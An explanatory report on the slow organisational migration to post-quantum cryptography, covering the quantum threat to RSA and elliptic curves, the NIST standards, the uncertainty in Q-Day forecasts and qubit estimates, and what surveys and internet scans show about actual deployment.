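# Slow adoption of post-quantum cryptography by organisations, and the missing deadline

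## What has to be replaced, and why the threat has no date

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) is a family of methods for encrypting and signing data. They run on ordinary computers, and cryptographers believe they would withstand attack by a quantum computer. Organisations need them because internet security relies on older methods, chiefly RSA and elliptic curves, that a large quantum computer could break. Specialists call such a machine a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), and they call the day one first works Q-Day. No CRQC exists yet, and nobody knows when one will.

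The mathematician Peter Shor published the attack in 1994, and official replacement standards have existed since August 2024, but organisations have been slow to switch. One possible explanation is that the threat has no date. Assessing that explanation requires some knowledge of what the old cryptography does, what would replace it, and how reliable the forecasts of Q-Day are.

### Keys, signatures and Shor's algorithm

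In public-key cryptography, each party holds two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. Computing the public key from the private one is easy, but ordinary computers cannot feasibly do the reverse, and the system's security depends on that difficulty.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the two computers need a secret that only they share. In a step called key establishment, each sends the other a public value and combines the value it receives with its own private one. Both get the same number, which an eavesdropper who saw only the public values cannot compute. Key establishment alone doesn't prove who is at the other end, so the server also sends a certificate, which is a signed file that ties its public key to its name, and a digital signature to show that it holds the matching private key. The two computers then use the shared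 secret to encrypt their traffic with a conventional cipher such as AES.

A software update needs a signature but not secrecy. The manufacturer signs the update with its private key, and the phone, which has the public key installed at the factory, rejects any update whose signature does not match. A payment from a banking app uses both key establishment and signatures. Key establishment hides the details in transit, while signatures show that the app has reached the real bank and, in many systems, that the customer's card or phone approved the order. There are many other uses. For elliptic curves alone, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) mention electronic passports, encrypted messaging, administrators' logins to cloud servers and small embedded devices in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*.

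Shor's algorithm removes the asymmetry. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes has the private key. The algorithm finds them by using a repeating pattern in the remainders of g, g², g³ and so on after division by N, where g is a chosen number. The remainders repeat every r steps. If r is even, the numbers just below and just above g^(r/2) will usually each share a factor with N. With N = 15 and g = 7, the remainders 7, 4, 13, 1 repeat, so r = 4 and g^(r/2) is 7², or 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) explains that a random g works at least half the time.

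For the 2048-bit numbers in common use, the sequence of powers is far too long for an ordinary computer to follow until it repeats. A quantum computer can evaluate the powers over a superposition of all the exponents, then apply the quantum Fourier transform to make the repeat length measurable. A closely related procedure recovers elliptic-curve private keys. With those keys, an attacker could read recorded connections, pose as the bank, or sign malware as the phone's maker.

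Organisations have to replace their public-key cryptography, but AES and similar ciphers are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. The best general quantum attack on AES-256 would take about 2^128 iterations, according to the figures in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), and no foreseeable machine could perform that many.

An attacker can also begin before a CRQC exists, by recording encrypted traffic now and storing it until a CRQC can decrypt it, which is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later". *AI and encryption* (Membrey, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already doing this. Membrey works for a company that sells post-quantum connections, but the logic holds regardless of the source, because later upgrades can't protect copies an attacker already has.

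Harvesting threatens key establishment but not most signatures. An attacker who can forge, in 2036, the kind of signature browsers accepted in 2026 gains nothing if browsers have stopped accepting the old method by then. But a car or a satellite may use the same fixed public key to check its updates for fifteen years or more, so the signature method chosen at the factory determines whether someone can forge an update near the end of its life.

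### The 2024 standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2024), published its first three post-quantum standards on 13 August 2024. FIPS 203 specifies a key-establishment method called ML-KEM. When a browser connects to a website, it sends a public key, the server uses the key to encrypt a random secret, and only the browser can decrypt the result. FIPS 204 and FIPS 205 specify two signature methods, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues 3 Post-Quantum Encryption Standards, Algorithms* quotes Dustin Moody, who heads the project at NIST, urging administrators to start at once "because full integration will take time". His advice gave no date for finishing.

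Signatures are harder to replace than key exchange, partly because the post-quantum versions are much larger. An elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes. The middle version of ML-DSA takes 3,309, according to *Combining Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), and a web connection normally carries several signatures. The same survey cites benchmarks in which ML-KEM adds little delay to a connection, while post-quantum certificates and signatures account for most of the data in the opening exchange. Signatures also need more coordination. The two ends of a connection can agree to use ML-KEM on their own, but a new kind of certificate needs support from the issuer, the server and every browser that will check it.

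Many of the connections that already use ML-KEM use it in a hybrid key exchange. The two computers run an elliptic-curve exchange and a post-quantum one and mix the two secrets into a single key, so an attacker must break both. This protects the connection if the newer mathematics, which has had fewer years of scrutiny, turns out to have a flaw. There is some reason for the precaution, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest on the same family of lattice problems, as the parameters in *Beyond LWE* (2026) show, and one discovery could weaken both. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes a theoretical quantum attack on that family. The AI company Anthropic published the attack on 30 November 2026 and says it poses no real-world risk today. According to Membrey, the attack beats older methods only on versions far larger than anyone uses. It is separate from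 the weaknesses in existing cryptography that AI companies disclosed in the same week.

### Mosca's rule

How soon an organisation has to migrate depends on its data as well as on when a CRQC is built. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, compared three quantities: x, the number of years the data must stay secret; y, the number of years the migration will take; and z, the number of years until a CRQC exists. If x + y is greater than z, some data will be exposed.

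For example, an insurer might send medical files that must stay secret for 10 years (x), need 5 years to migrate (y), and have 8 years before the old encryption can be broken (z). Here x + y is 15, seven more than z. A file sent just before the migration ends in year 5 must stay secret until year 15, but anyone who recorded it can read it from year 8, seven years too early. A file sent today must stay secret until year 10, so it becomes readable two years too early. To protect every file, the insurer would have had to start migrating seven years ago.

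If x and y stay the same and z is 12, files from the first two years of the migration are safe, but later ones become readable up to three years too early. If z is 15, starting today is just in time. If z is 25, the insurer could wait ten years to start and still lose no secrets. The latest safe start is z − x − y years from now, so each year of uncertainty about z adds a year of uncertainty about when to start. An organisation can work out x, and with more difficulty y, from its own contracts and systems, but it can't work out z that way.

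Uncertainty about z matters less at the extremes. A ministry with thirty-year secrets and a five-year migration should begin at once for any z below 35, and most forecasts are well below that. A signature on an ordinary login has x = 0, so with y = 5 and z = 8 its owner can wait three years before starting. This is a large part of why most migration plans put key establishment first. The difficult cases are those in between, where x + y is around ten to twenty years. For these, the answer can be anything from "already late" to "no hurry", depending on which z one chooses from the range that informed people consider possible.

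### Expert forecasts

The longest-running attempt to estimate z is an annual survey by the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body for the financial sector, and evolutionQ, a security company that Mosca co-founded. In an early edition, the institute acknowledged that experts generally say they do not know when such machines will exist. Each expert instead picks a likelihood range for a CRQC within each of several periods, from 5 to 30 years. The report averages the answers twice, once using the bottom of each range and once using the top. The two published figures are therefore interpretations of the same replies, one pessimistic about the technology and one optimistic, rather than a margin of error.

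Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) puts the chance of a CRQC within ten years at about 19% on a low estimate and 34% on a high one. The high estimate had been 31% the year before. In the next edition, the estimates rose to 28% and 49%. Membrey notes that these are the highest in the survey's history and describes them as up to "an almost 50-50 chance", though that is true only of the high estimate.

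The rise is probably real, but its size deserves some caution. The ten-year window slides forward with each edition, which could lift the number by a few points even if no expert changed their mind. The panel is also small, and has shrunk from 37 people in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and 26 in the latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, so a few departures could move the average. evolutionQ also sells quantum-safe products, an interest that the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses.

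*Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, uses a different method and gives a lower forecast. It combines several signals, including the growth in qubit counts, in a simulation. It puts the chance of a CRQC at about one in six by 2035, near 30% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050, with an 80% range for its arrival of roughly 2032 to 2060. Changing the weight on each signal moves the 2035 figure between about one in twelve and one in four. Expert opinion and the hardware models differ by more than a decade, with one pointing to the late 2030s and the other to the early 2050s.

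The insurer needs to know the chance that z is below 15, because its x + y = 15. That chance is higher in the survey than the ten-year figures, as Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security* reports. *Quantum Horizon* puts it nearer 30%. Either estimate would justify starting if the files matter. But a probability doesn't set a deadline for finishing, and two careful managers with different tolerance for risk can read the same forecast and choose starting dates years apart.

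### How many qubits an attack needs

The other way to approach z is to work out how large the machine has to be. Physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, make errors far too often to run Shor's algorithm directly. Engineers plan to group many of them into each logical qubit, constantly check for and correct errors, and compute with the logical qubits. The first step in an estimate is to count the logical qubits and Toffoli gates, the resource-intensive elementary steps, needed for the algorithm's arithmetic. Converting those counts into physical qubits and hours requires choosing an error-correcting code and assuming an error rate and a speed for the hardware, and each of these choices affects the result.

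Gidney and Ekerå estimated in 2019 that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA number in eight hours, though they described their figures as ballpark numbers. They assumed superconducting qubits on a flat grid, each connected only to its neighbours, with one error per thousand operations, a microsecond for each round of error correction, and a control system that reacts in ten microseconds. The earlier estimates they collected run from 6.5 billion qubits in 2009 to 170 million in 2019, based on varying assumptions.

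Six years later, Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, kept the same hardware assumptions and reduced the total to under a million qubits, though the run takes longer, at just under a week. Because the assumed hardware is the same, the twentyfold saving comes entirely from theory. Approximate arithmetic cut the number of logical qubits. A denser code stores each idle logical qubit in 430 physical qubits, compared with 1,352 for an active one. A more efficient way of preparing the special states that Toffoli gates consume saved most of the rest. The total is 897,864 qubits, which Gidney rounded up to leave some slack. Gidney saw no way to reduce it another tenfold without changing the hardware assumptions.

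Two papers in March 2026 gave lower estimates, using different methods. Babbush and colleagues, mostly at Google, kept the flat grid of superconducting qubits but targeted elliptic-curve keys, which are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength. They estimate that breaking a 256-bit key would take about 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, which they convert into fewer than 500,000 physical qubits running for about 20 minutes. The previous lowest comparable estimate was about 9 million physical qubits.

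In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider a different kind of machine, which would hold single atoms in laser beams and move them during the computation so that any qubit can interact with distant ones. This allows error-correcting codes in which close to a third of the qubits in a block carry information, whereas a flat grid uses hundreds of physical qubits for each logical one. However, they assume that a round of error correction takes one millisecond, a thousand times as long as Google's, and recent experiments on smaller systems took several milliseconds. All nine authors list an affiliation with Oratomic, a company in Pasadena.

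The short running times in the paper require more than its headline figure of 10,000 qubits. A layout with about 12,000 atoms would need about 264 days to break one elliptic-curve key, and the smallest layout, with 9,739 atoms, would need more than three times as long. Finishing in ten days would require about 26,000 atoms and a kind of parallel operation that researchers have tested only in small simulations. Breaking RSA would be harder still. Other designs are appearing quickly. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) relies on superconducting circuits that suppress one type of error in the hardware, and its estimate for RSA-2048 doubles to about 45,000 qubits in a less favourable case.

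| Estimate | Target | Machine assumed | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | Flat superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | Same | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Same | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Movable atoms | About 12,000 | About 264 days |
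| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Movable atoms, parallel operation | About 26,000 | About 10 days |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | Movable atoms, parallel operation | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

Only the first two rows of the table differ solely in method, so better methods do not account for the whole fall in the fourth column from 20 million qubits to a few tens of thousands. A machine that needs fewer qubits will also not necessarily be built sooner. Babbush and colleagues point out that in a design using under 100,000 superconducting qubits, each qubit would need ten connections, some of them long-range. They consider half a million simply wired qubits the likelier engineering path. Some corrections also raise the estimates. Ivezic (2026) objects in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From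 Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's figure assumes a grid with no defective qubits, which real factories do not produce.

### What machines can do now

These papers lower the requirement for breaking a key, but none reports a machine that came closer to doing it. Current hardware is still much smaller than required. Cain and colleagues report that, in state-of-the-art experiments, researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array without computing on them, and have run error-corrected operations on up to about 500. They write that combining these achievements in a single apparatus and scaling it up still poses "substantial engineering challenges".

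Logical qubits are the better measure, if people mean the same thing by the term. *Scalable logical qubits* (2026) says developers apply it loosely to today's prototypes, and proposes tracking reliability, scale, capability and performance together. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (2026), a plan for the US Department of Energy, gives a plausible path for the best available machine: 1 to 10 logical qubits in 2026, 60 to 200 in 2029, and 1,000 to 2,000 in 2031 to 2033, when it could also run a billion or more hard operations. The Google estimate for breaking an elliptic-curve key is 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates, so the last of those machines would be big enough. On that path z is roughly five to seven years, at the early edge of the range in *Quantum Horizon*.

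The blueprint also describes progress by any single manufacturer as unpredictable, and some people doubt the whole curve. *The NISQ Trap* (2026), a polemic about eight years of quantum demonstrations that ordinary computers later imitated, is a useful check on the US government's goal of a "fault-tolerant" machine by 2028. The department's target is 150 to 250 logical qubits running circuits of 100,000 hard gates, about a thousandth of the gates that the elliptic-curve attack needs, so the government could meet its goal in full and leave every key in use intact.

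Babbush and colleagues expect z to remain hard to estimate even as it shrinks. They argue that quantum computing advances in jumps as engineers overcome successive scaling obstacles, so a team that has overcome them all might go quickly from breaking a 32-bit toy key to breaking a real 256-bit one. A public demonstration on a 32-bit key might then mean that the migration had already failed. They also expect developers to publish less as they get closer to a CRQC, and they withheld their own circuits, releasing instead a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. They suggest that the first sign of a working CRQC could be a theft of cryptocurrency.

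So the people best placed to estimate z do not base their advice on it. Gidney endorses a draft NIST timetable for retiring the old methods between 2030 and 2035, although he does not expect a large enough machine by 2030. He explains, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." That is a sound argument for moving early, but a chief financial officer still has no date on which the harm begins.

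Organisations have carried out one comparable repair for which everyone involved knew the deadline to the day. In the late 1990s they searched their software for programs that stored years as two digits and could fail on or around 1 January 2000, a fault known as Y2K.

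## How far organisations have got: surveys and internet scans

Surveys put the share of organisations working on post-quantum cryptography anywhere from 5% to 87%, while direct tests of public websites find that nearly half already support it for key establishment. These figures measure different things, but together they suggest that most organisations have at least considered the migration and that between a tenth and a quarter have begun practical work. A few technology companies are responsible for most of the protection that outside tests can detect.

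### What the surveys asked

Entrust, which sells certificates and hardware for storing keys, commissions a regular survey from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. For Entrust's *2026 Global State of Post-Quantum and Cryptographic Security Trends*, published in January 2026, Ponemon asked IT and security staff, "Is your organization preparing for the post-quantum threat?" Thirty-eight percent said yes, down from 41% the year before. Another 29% said their organisation knew of the potential impact but had not started on a strategy, and 31% said it had not considered the matter. The respondents worked in North America, Britain and Ireland, the German-speaking countries, Indonesia and Singapore. The introduction gives their number as 4,149, but the methods section gives 2,925, which matches the sum of the country totals. The report gives no dates for the fieldwork.

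Ponemon also asked when a quantum computer would be able to break RSA and elliptic curves. About half the respondents (51%) said within five years, and another 24% said in five to ten. They are more pessimistic than the specialists in the Global Risk Institute's survey. Only 38% work for an organisation that is preparing, so at least 13% expect such a computer within five years but work for an organisation that is not preparing. Ignorance among the staff can't explain the delay in those organisations. But 31% of the respondents held staff or technician posts, and their employers don't have to act on their forecasts.

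*The Quantum Execution Gap* (2026), a report by DigiCert, a large issuer of certificates, found much more activity. The polling firm Propeller Insights surveyed 1,001 IT and security decision-makers online for the report in May 2026, half in the United States and the rest in Britain and Australia. Of these, 87% said their organisations were planning, testing or implementing post-quantum projects. Only 7% said that more than half of their certificates used quantum-safe or hybrid cryptography, an increase of less than two percentage points in a year. The report does not give the exact wording of the questions behind these results.

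The lowest figure comes from a 2025 poll of more than 2,600 people by ISACA, an international association for IT auditors and security professionals. Only 5% said their organisation had a defined quantum computing strategy, but this doesn't directly measure progress on post-quantum cryptography. A drug company might have such a strategy because it hopes to simulate molecules, and a retailer with no use for a quantum computer might still be replacing its encryption. In the same poll, 55% of organisations had taken no steps to prepare for quantum computing. Among those that had taken some, 38% were exploring quantum-safe cryptography, or at most 17% of all organisations in the poll.

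Financial regulators have also surveyed the institutions they supervise. Early in 2026, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA, 2026) surveyed its banks and scored their preparedness at 2.3 out of 10. About half of the banks had no formal post-quantum plan, and 32% had not started the transition. The score is an index of awareness, planning, pilots and practical preparedness, so it does not mean that 23% of banks are ready. Pilots scored lowest, at 1.8, and 71% of the banks had never carried out or planned a test. The consultant Ivezic (2026), in *HKMA Gives Hong Kong Banks a 2.3 Out of 10*, points out that the regulator disclosed neither how many banks replied nor a scoring method that others could reproduce. Ivezic also reports a survey by the Swiss regulator, FINMA, which found in July 2026 that 72% of 60 institutions had neither planned nor implemented any quantum-safe measures.

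*Regulator and Industry Perspectives on the Current Plan for PQC Transition* (2025), by Cambridge Consultants, is the best-documented of these studies. The British government commissioned it, and it covers energy, finance, healthcare, telecoms and transport. Researchers interviewed 21 people and ran an online survey over ten days in February 2025. Respondents chose which of five statements best described their organisation's migration. Of the 52 who gave usable replies, 23% said it was under way, 69% were developing a strategy but had not begun to carry it out, and 8% were aware of the need but not ready to start. Nobody chose "not started and not considering right now". The researchers had excluded anyone unfamiliar with post-quantum security and every organisation of fewer than 250 people, which makes that result less encouraging.

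| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Consultants | February 2025 | 52 senior staff in UK infrastructure | 23% | Migration under way |
| ISACA | 2025 | Over 2,600 professionals, including auditors and risk staff | 5% | A defined quantum computing strategy |
| Entrust | Not stated; published January 2026 | 2,925 IT and security staff | 38% | "Preparing", as the respondent understands it |
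| HKMA | Early 2026 | Hong Kong banks, number undisclosed | About half | No formal post-quantum plan |
| DigiCert | May 2026 | 1,001 decision-makers | 87% | Planning, testing or implementing |
| DigiCert | May 2026 | The same | 7% | More than half of certificates quantum-safe or hybrid |

### How 87%, 38%, 7% and 5% can all be true

Suppose an insurer has assigned one employee to draft a migration plan. It has tested nothing, uses RSA certificates throughout, and has no interest in using quantum computers itself. In DigiCert's survey, it would count among the 87% because it is planning, but not among the 7%. It would answer no to ISACA's question about a quantum computing strategy. Its answer to Entrust's question could be yes or no, because managers could disagree about whether a half-written plan counts as "preparing".

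DigiCert's 87% covers everything from a first plan to full deployment. Planning normally produces a risk assessment and a transition plan, but only half of respondents had carried out a quantum risk assessment and 45% had developed a transition plan. At least 42% therefore said their organisation was planning, testing or implementing even though it had no transition plan.

The 7% figure, by contrast, is a strict measure, because certificates belong to the signature part of the migration, which most plans leave until later. An organisation could follow official advice exactly, move all its key establishment to ML-KEM first, and still have no quantum-safe certificates.

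The results also depend on who was asked. ISACA polled many people in audit, governance and risk, and 40% of them did not know their company's plans for quantum computing. Some of their employers may have had strategies they had not heard of. DigiCert polled decision-makers, who were more likely to know about a plan but would also look bad if they admitted to having none.

Some of the gap might be real progress, since more than a year separates the British survey from DigiCert's, but the repeated surveys show only a little. The share of organisations preparing fell in Entrust's survey, and DigiCert's certificate figure barely moved. The best sign of progress is that the share of Entrust's preparing organisations that were at the testing stage rose from 10% to 21%, or from about 4% to about 8% of all respondents.

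The survey results fall in a much narrower range than 5% to 87% when only practical work is compared, though the activities are not identical. In Entrust's survey, 8% were testing. In Hong Kong, 29% of the banks that replied had carried out or planned some testing, and 39% of those described a completed trial, or about 11% of all respondents. ISACA's poll implies that at most 17% were exploring quantum-safe cryptography. In the British sample, which excluded uninformed respondents, 23% said they were migrating.

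### How much weight the answers will bear

Entrust's figures for practical work conflict. The 8% comes from a chart showing what stage preparing organisations had reached. In that chart, 44% were building a strategy, 32% were compiling an inventory or making their systems easier to change, 21% were testing, and 3% were unsure. Elsewhere, the report says 38% were testing and 33% were implementing. The main text describes these as shares of all respondents, but the foreword describes them as shares of those preparing.

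The figures are inconsistent on either reading. If they describe all respondents, 71% were testing or implementing when only 38% were preparing. If they describe only the organisations that were preparing, about 27% of all respondents were testing or implementing, more than three times the 8% in the chart. The chart has no category for implementing, so some organisations at that stage may have chosen another answer, which might explain part of the difference, but readers can't tell which number to use.

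Entrust and DigiCert, the two companies with the largest surveys, both stand to gain from a finding that customers are worried but behind schedule. Entrust's foreword recommends a type of product that Entrust sells, and DigiCert's report ends with an advertisement for its own planning service. This doesn't make their numbers wrong. Supervisors in Hong Kong and Switzerland, who have nothing to sell, found even less preparation among banks than Entrust found across all industries. Their results suggest that DigiCert's 87% overstates how many organisations are doing serious work.

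The survey's low response rate is a bigger problem than its sponsorship. Ponemon's sampling frame contained 133,760 people, and 2.2% of them gave usable replies. People who care about a subject are more likely to complete a questionnaire on it, so the true share of organisations preparing could well be below 38%. Because so few people replied, the fall from 41% to 38% may also reflect only a change in who chose to answer.

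Cambridge Consultants are unusually open about the quality of their online sample. A recruitment firm sent the questionnaire to 1,293 people it had already screened, and 80 of them met the criteria and finished it. The researchers then discarded the answers of 28 of these supposedly senior security staff, about a third, because they had answered implausibly fast, appeared to be outside Britain or had ticked the first option each time. DigiCert publishes neither a response rate nor the number of replies it rejected, so outsiders cannot judge whether its 1,001 responses include a similar proportion of unusable ones.

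Even careful respondents may overstate their organisation's progress. All 11 healthcare respondents in the British survey said their organisation was actively developing a strategy, but healthcare interviewees in the same study described preparation as minimal. Half of the telecoms respondents said migration was already under way, although telecoms scored lowest of the five sectors for managing its existing cryptography. The survey had only 52 respondents in total, so a few optimistic answers can substantially change a sector's result.

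### What researchers find when they test the servers

Internet scans test servers directly, so they don't rely on what organisations report about themselves. At the start of a web connection, the browser lists the key-exchange methods it supports and the server picks one. Researchers can connect to thousands of servers, offer ML-KEM, and record which ones accept it. The server also sends its certificate, which shows the signature method.

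Dubey and Varshney (2026) used an automated Chrome browser and other tools to visit 32,011 domains, almost all from a ranking of popular sites, for *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet*. On 49.3% of the domains, the browser and server agreed on a hybrid key exchange. The rest used only the old methods. About one domain in six still used TLS 1.2, an older version of the web's encryption protocol that is not suited to the new key exchange, so those sites need to upgrade the protocol first.

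Support is a little lower among ordinary organisations. Loizou and Ghadafi (2026), in *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors*, tested 4,665 British organisations in ten sectors on 30 June 2026, including builders, law firms and universities that would not appear in a popularity ranking. Of the 4,063 websites they could reach, 44.0% supported post-quantum key exchange, nearly always in the same hybrid form. The commercial samples are the first 500 suitable entries for each sector in a company database, not a random selection, so the figure is only a rough guide to British organisations in general.

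Email lags far behind websites. Loizou and Ghadafi also tested the servers that receive each organisation's mail, and only 6.4% of those they could reach supported the new key exchange. Of the 3,510 organisations with both a reachable website and a reachable mail server, 144 supported it on both. The gap matters for "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks because an emailed contract or diagnosis may stay sensitive for much longer than a visit to a company's home page.

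Neither team found a post-quantum signature on any certificate they examined, and all the certificates used RSA or elliptic curves. This fits the findings of MITRE, an American research organisation, that post-quantum key exchange was shipping while signatures lagged, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*.

Loizou and Ghadafi found no post-quantum certificates, which is hard to reconcile with DigiCert's survey, in which 7% of organisations said they had moved more than half of their certificates. If the 7% figure were right and those organisations' website certificates were typical of the rest, Loizou and Ghadafi should have found well over a hundred. Some of DigiCert's respondents may have been thinking of internal certificates, which an organisation can issue and check for itself without waiting for browser makers. Others probably counted a website with hybrid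 key exchange as having a hybrid certificate. Many would also have been guessing, since fewer than half had an inventory of their cryptography and the average organisation in Entrust's survey has about 30,000 certificates.

### Protection that nobody in the organisation chose

The same scans show why a protected website is weak evidence of what its owner has done. Many organisations put their sites behind a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare that keeps copies of pages on its own servers around the world. A visitor's browser then makes an encrypted connection to Cloudflare's server, which holds the certificate and agrees the key. When Cloudflare turned on hybrid key exchange by default, its customers' sites began to offer it.

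Browsers changed in much the same way. Dubey and Varshney list the first browser versions to use the hybrid method by default, including Chrome 131, Firefox 132 and Safari 26. Common software libraries such as OpenSSL have also added it. A small law firm whose staff accept routine browser updates and whose website is served through Cloudflare may therefore have post-quantum key exchange with its online visitors, even if no one at the firm has heard of ML-KEM.

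Loizou and Ghadafi measured how much of the British total came about this way. Cloudflare served 1,312 of the websites they reached, and 95% of those supported post-quantum key exchange, compared with about 20% of the rest. Excluding sites served by Amazon and Fastly, another content delivery network, lowers the latter share to about 11%. The hosting companies 20i and Krystal each had more than a hundred sites in the sample, none of which supported post-quantum key exchange.

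In the same study, an organisation's provider predicted whether its site supported post-quantum key exchange much better than its sector did. Given one site with support and one without, a statistical model using only the sectors would pick the one with support 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model using only the providers would pick it 96% of the time. Adding the sector to the provider model improved the result by less than one percentage point.

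Whether an organisation's email has post-quantum support depends almost entirely on its mail provider. All 242 organisations that used Google's mail servers had it, and none of the 1,714 that used Microsoft's did. If Microsoft switched it on for those customers, the share of protected mail servers in the sample would rise from 6% to about 51%, without the customers having to decide anything.

The pattern holds beyond Britain. Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested a million domains from 11 places around the world in July 2025, November 2025 and March 2026. They attribute nearly 70% of post-quantum deployment to Cloudflare and Fastly, and found that national migration timetables bore little relation to what servers in each country supported.

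Scans sometimes find more protection than you would expect from surveys. In Entrust's survey, 31% of respondents in Britain and Ireland said their organisation was preparing, yet 44% of the British websites in the later scan already had post-quantum key exchange. The samples differ, but the simplest explanation is that some organisations have this protection without having prepared for it. Retail was the only major industry in DigiCert's survey where more respondents felt unprepared than highly prepared, but in the British scan it had the second-highest share of protected websites, at 51%, behind government.

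Findings on government sites suggest that a sector average may mean little. Dubey and Varshney rate post-quantum adoption in government as "none", using a sample whose listed examples are Indian sites, while Loizou and Ghadafi found post-quantum support on 56% of British government websites. The same British bodies did badly on email, and only two had support on both their website and their email. Separate choices of web host and mail provider could easily produce this pattern, which would be unlikely if the civil service had worked through a migration plan.

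Provider-driven adoption shows that a large change can happen quickly even when nobody knows the date of Q-Day, as long as a few capable companies control the relevant software and can make the change for everyone. The rising share of protected websites is poor evidence that ordinary organisations have overcome whatever was holding them back, because most of them had no decision to make.

### What a scan leaves out

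A scan reaches only the servers that an organisation exposes to the public. The organisation also has databases, backups, payment systems, factory controllers, links between offices and keys that sign software updates. An outsider can't connect to most of these, and they tend to be older and harder to change than a website. When a site uses a content delivery network, a test from the visitor's side checks only the connection to that network. The connection from the network to the organisation's own server may still use the old cryptography.

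Scans can also understate an organisation's progress. A bank might have spent three years moving its internal systems to ML-KEM and still count as unprotected because a marketing agency hosts its public website on a service without ML-KEM. Scanners also can't detect plans, budgets or supplier contracts. The British and European timetables put those steps first, so an organisation could be on schedule before a scan detects any change.

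A server that supports ML-KEM does not use it for every connection. The two ends must choose a method they both support, so the server will usually fall back to an elliptic curve alone when an older device connects. Dubey and Varshney opened the same Indian bank's website on two devices and got a modern connection on one and TLS 1.2 on the other. Even if a scan counted the bank as protected, an attacker could still record traffic from customers with old phones and decrypt it later with a quantum computer.

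A survey covers the whole organisation but relies on what one employee knows and is willing to admit. A scan is accurate, but only about a small part of the organisation's systems, where migration is unusually easy. Nobody has published a study that checks survey answers against internal systems in the same organisations, and without one it is not possible to say with any confidence how much of the migration is complete. Until then, the 44% and 49.3% are best read as upper limits on progress with key establishment in general, because it has been easiest on websites.

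### The barriers respondents name

DigiCert asked survey respondents to name their biggest challenge in becoming quantum-safe. The most common answer was complexity across legacy systems (26%), followed by budget and the effect on performance (19% each) and a shortage of skills (10%). Uncertain standards, problems making systems work together and lack of executive support each got 8%, and 3% said they did not know where to start.

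DigiCert concludes that executive support is no longer one of the main barriers. That is doubtful because the answers add up to about 100%, which means that each person gave only one. A reluctant board can hold up a third of organisations and still be the biggest problem in only a few. Ponemon let Entrust's respondents choose three concerns, and 33% included a lack of sponsorship from senior leaders and the board. In the British study, where people could also give several answers, 15% chose this.

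There is some evidence against the concern about performance, at least for websites. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found no meaningful increase in connection time from post-quantum key exchange across the servers they tested, although Google had earlier measured a 4% increase in the median for Chrome on desktop computers. But DigiCert's respondents were talking about their whole organisations, not only their websites. A card reader or an industrial sensor has far less room than a web server for the larger post-quantum signatures, and the scans contain no information about either device.

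Hong Kong's banks most often cited obstacles outside their own organisations. Ivezic reports that 87% ranked dependence on critical third parties among their top three obstacles to working with the industry, and 85% did the same for the lack of clear plans from technology suppliers. Suppliers' plans matter partly because a bank that doesn't know when its payment software will support ML-KEM can't schedule its own work, even if it takes the quantum threat seriously.

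Most of the surveys did not let respondents name the lack of a deadline for the threat itself as a barrier. None of DigiCert's eight answers or Entrust's nine concerns mentions a date, and ISACA's announcement gives no figures on barriers. Their results are therefore not evidence that the missing deadline is unimportant.

The British study, by Cambridge Consultants, came closest. Its list included "Lack of clarity on timelines for quantum threat", which 13 of the 52 respondents (25%) selected, placing it eighth out of fifteen. The skills gap came first with 42%, and 37% said that other IT spending took priority. Cost, the lack of a business case, the lack of relevant standards and waiting for the technology to evolve each got 35%. Unclear timelines were selected most often in telecoms, by 6 of 16 respondents, and by nobody in energy. Even if the 52 had been a random sample, the true overall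 figure could lie between about 15% and 38%.

The question's format is also unclear. According to the report, respondents picked their top three barriers, but the printed questionnaire says to select all that apply. The published percentages add up to 371%, an average of 3.7 answers per person, so at least some people chose more than three. Respondents could tick "unclear timelines" without leaving out a barrier they thought more important, which makes the 25% a weaker endorsement than the report implies.

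However, an unknown Q-Day could explain several of the more popular answers. A security manager writing a business case has to say when the loss would occur. Without that, the project is easy to rank below others with clear dates, and it is hard to refute a colleague who proposes waiting for better technology. The manager might then tick "lack of business case" or "other IT spend" without thinking of the missing date as a separate barrier. An organisation that has not started may not have met any barriers. So a list of reported barriers can suggest explanations for delay but can't do much to test them.

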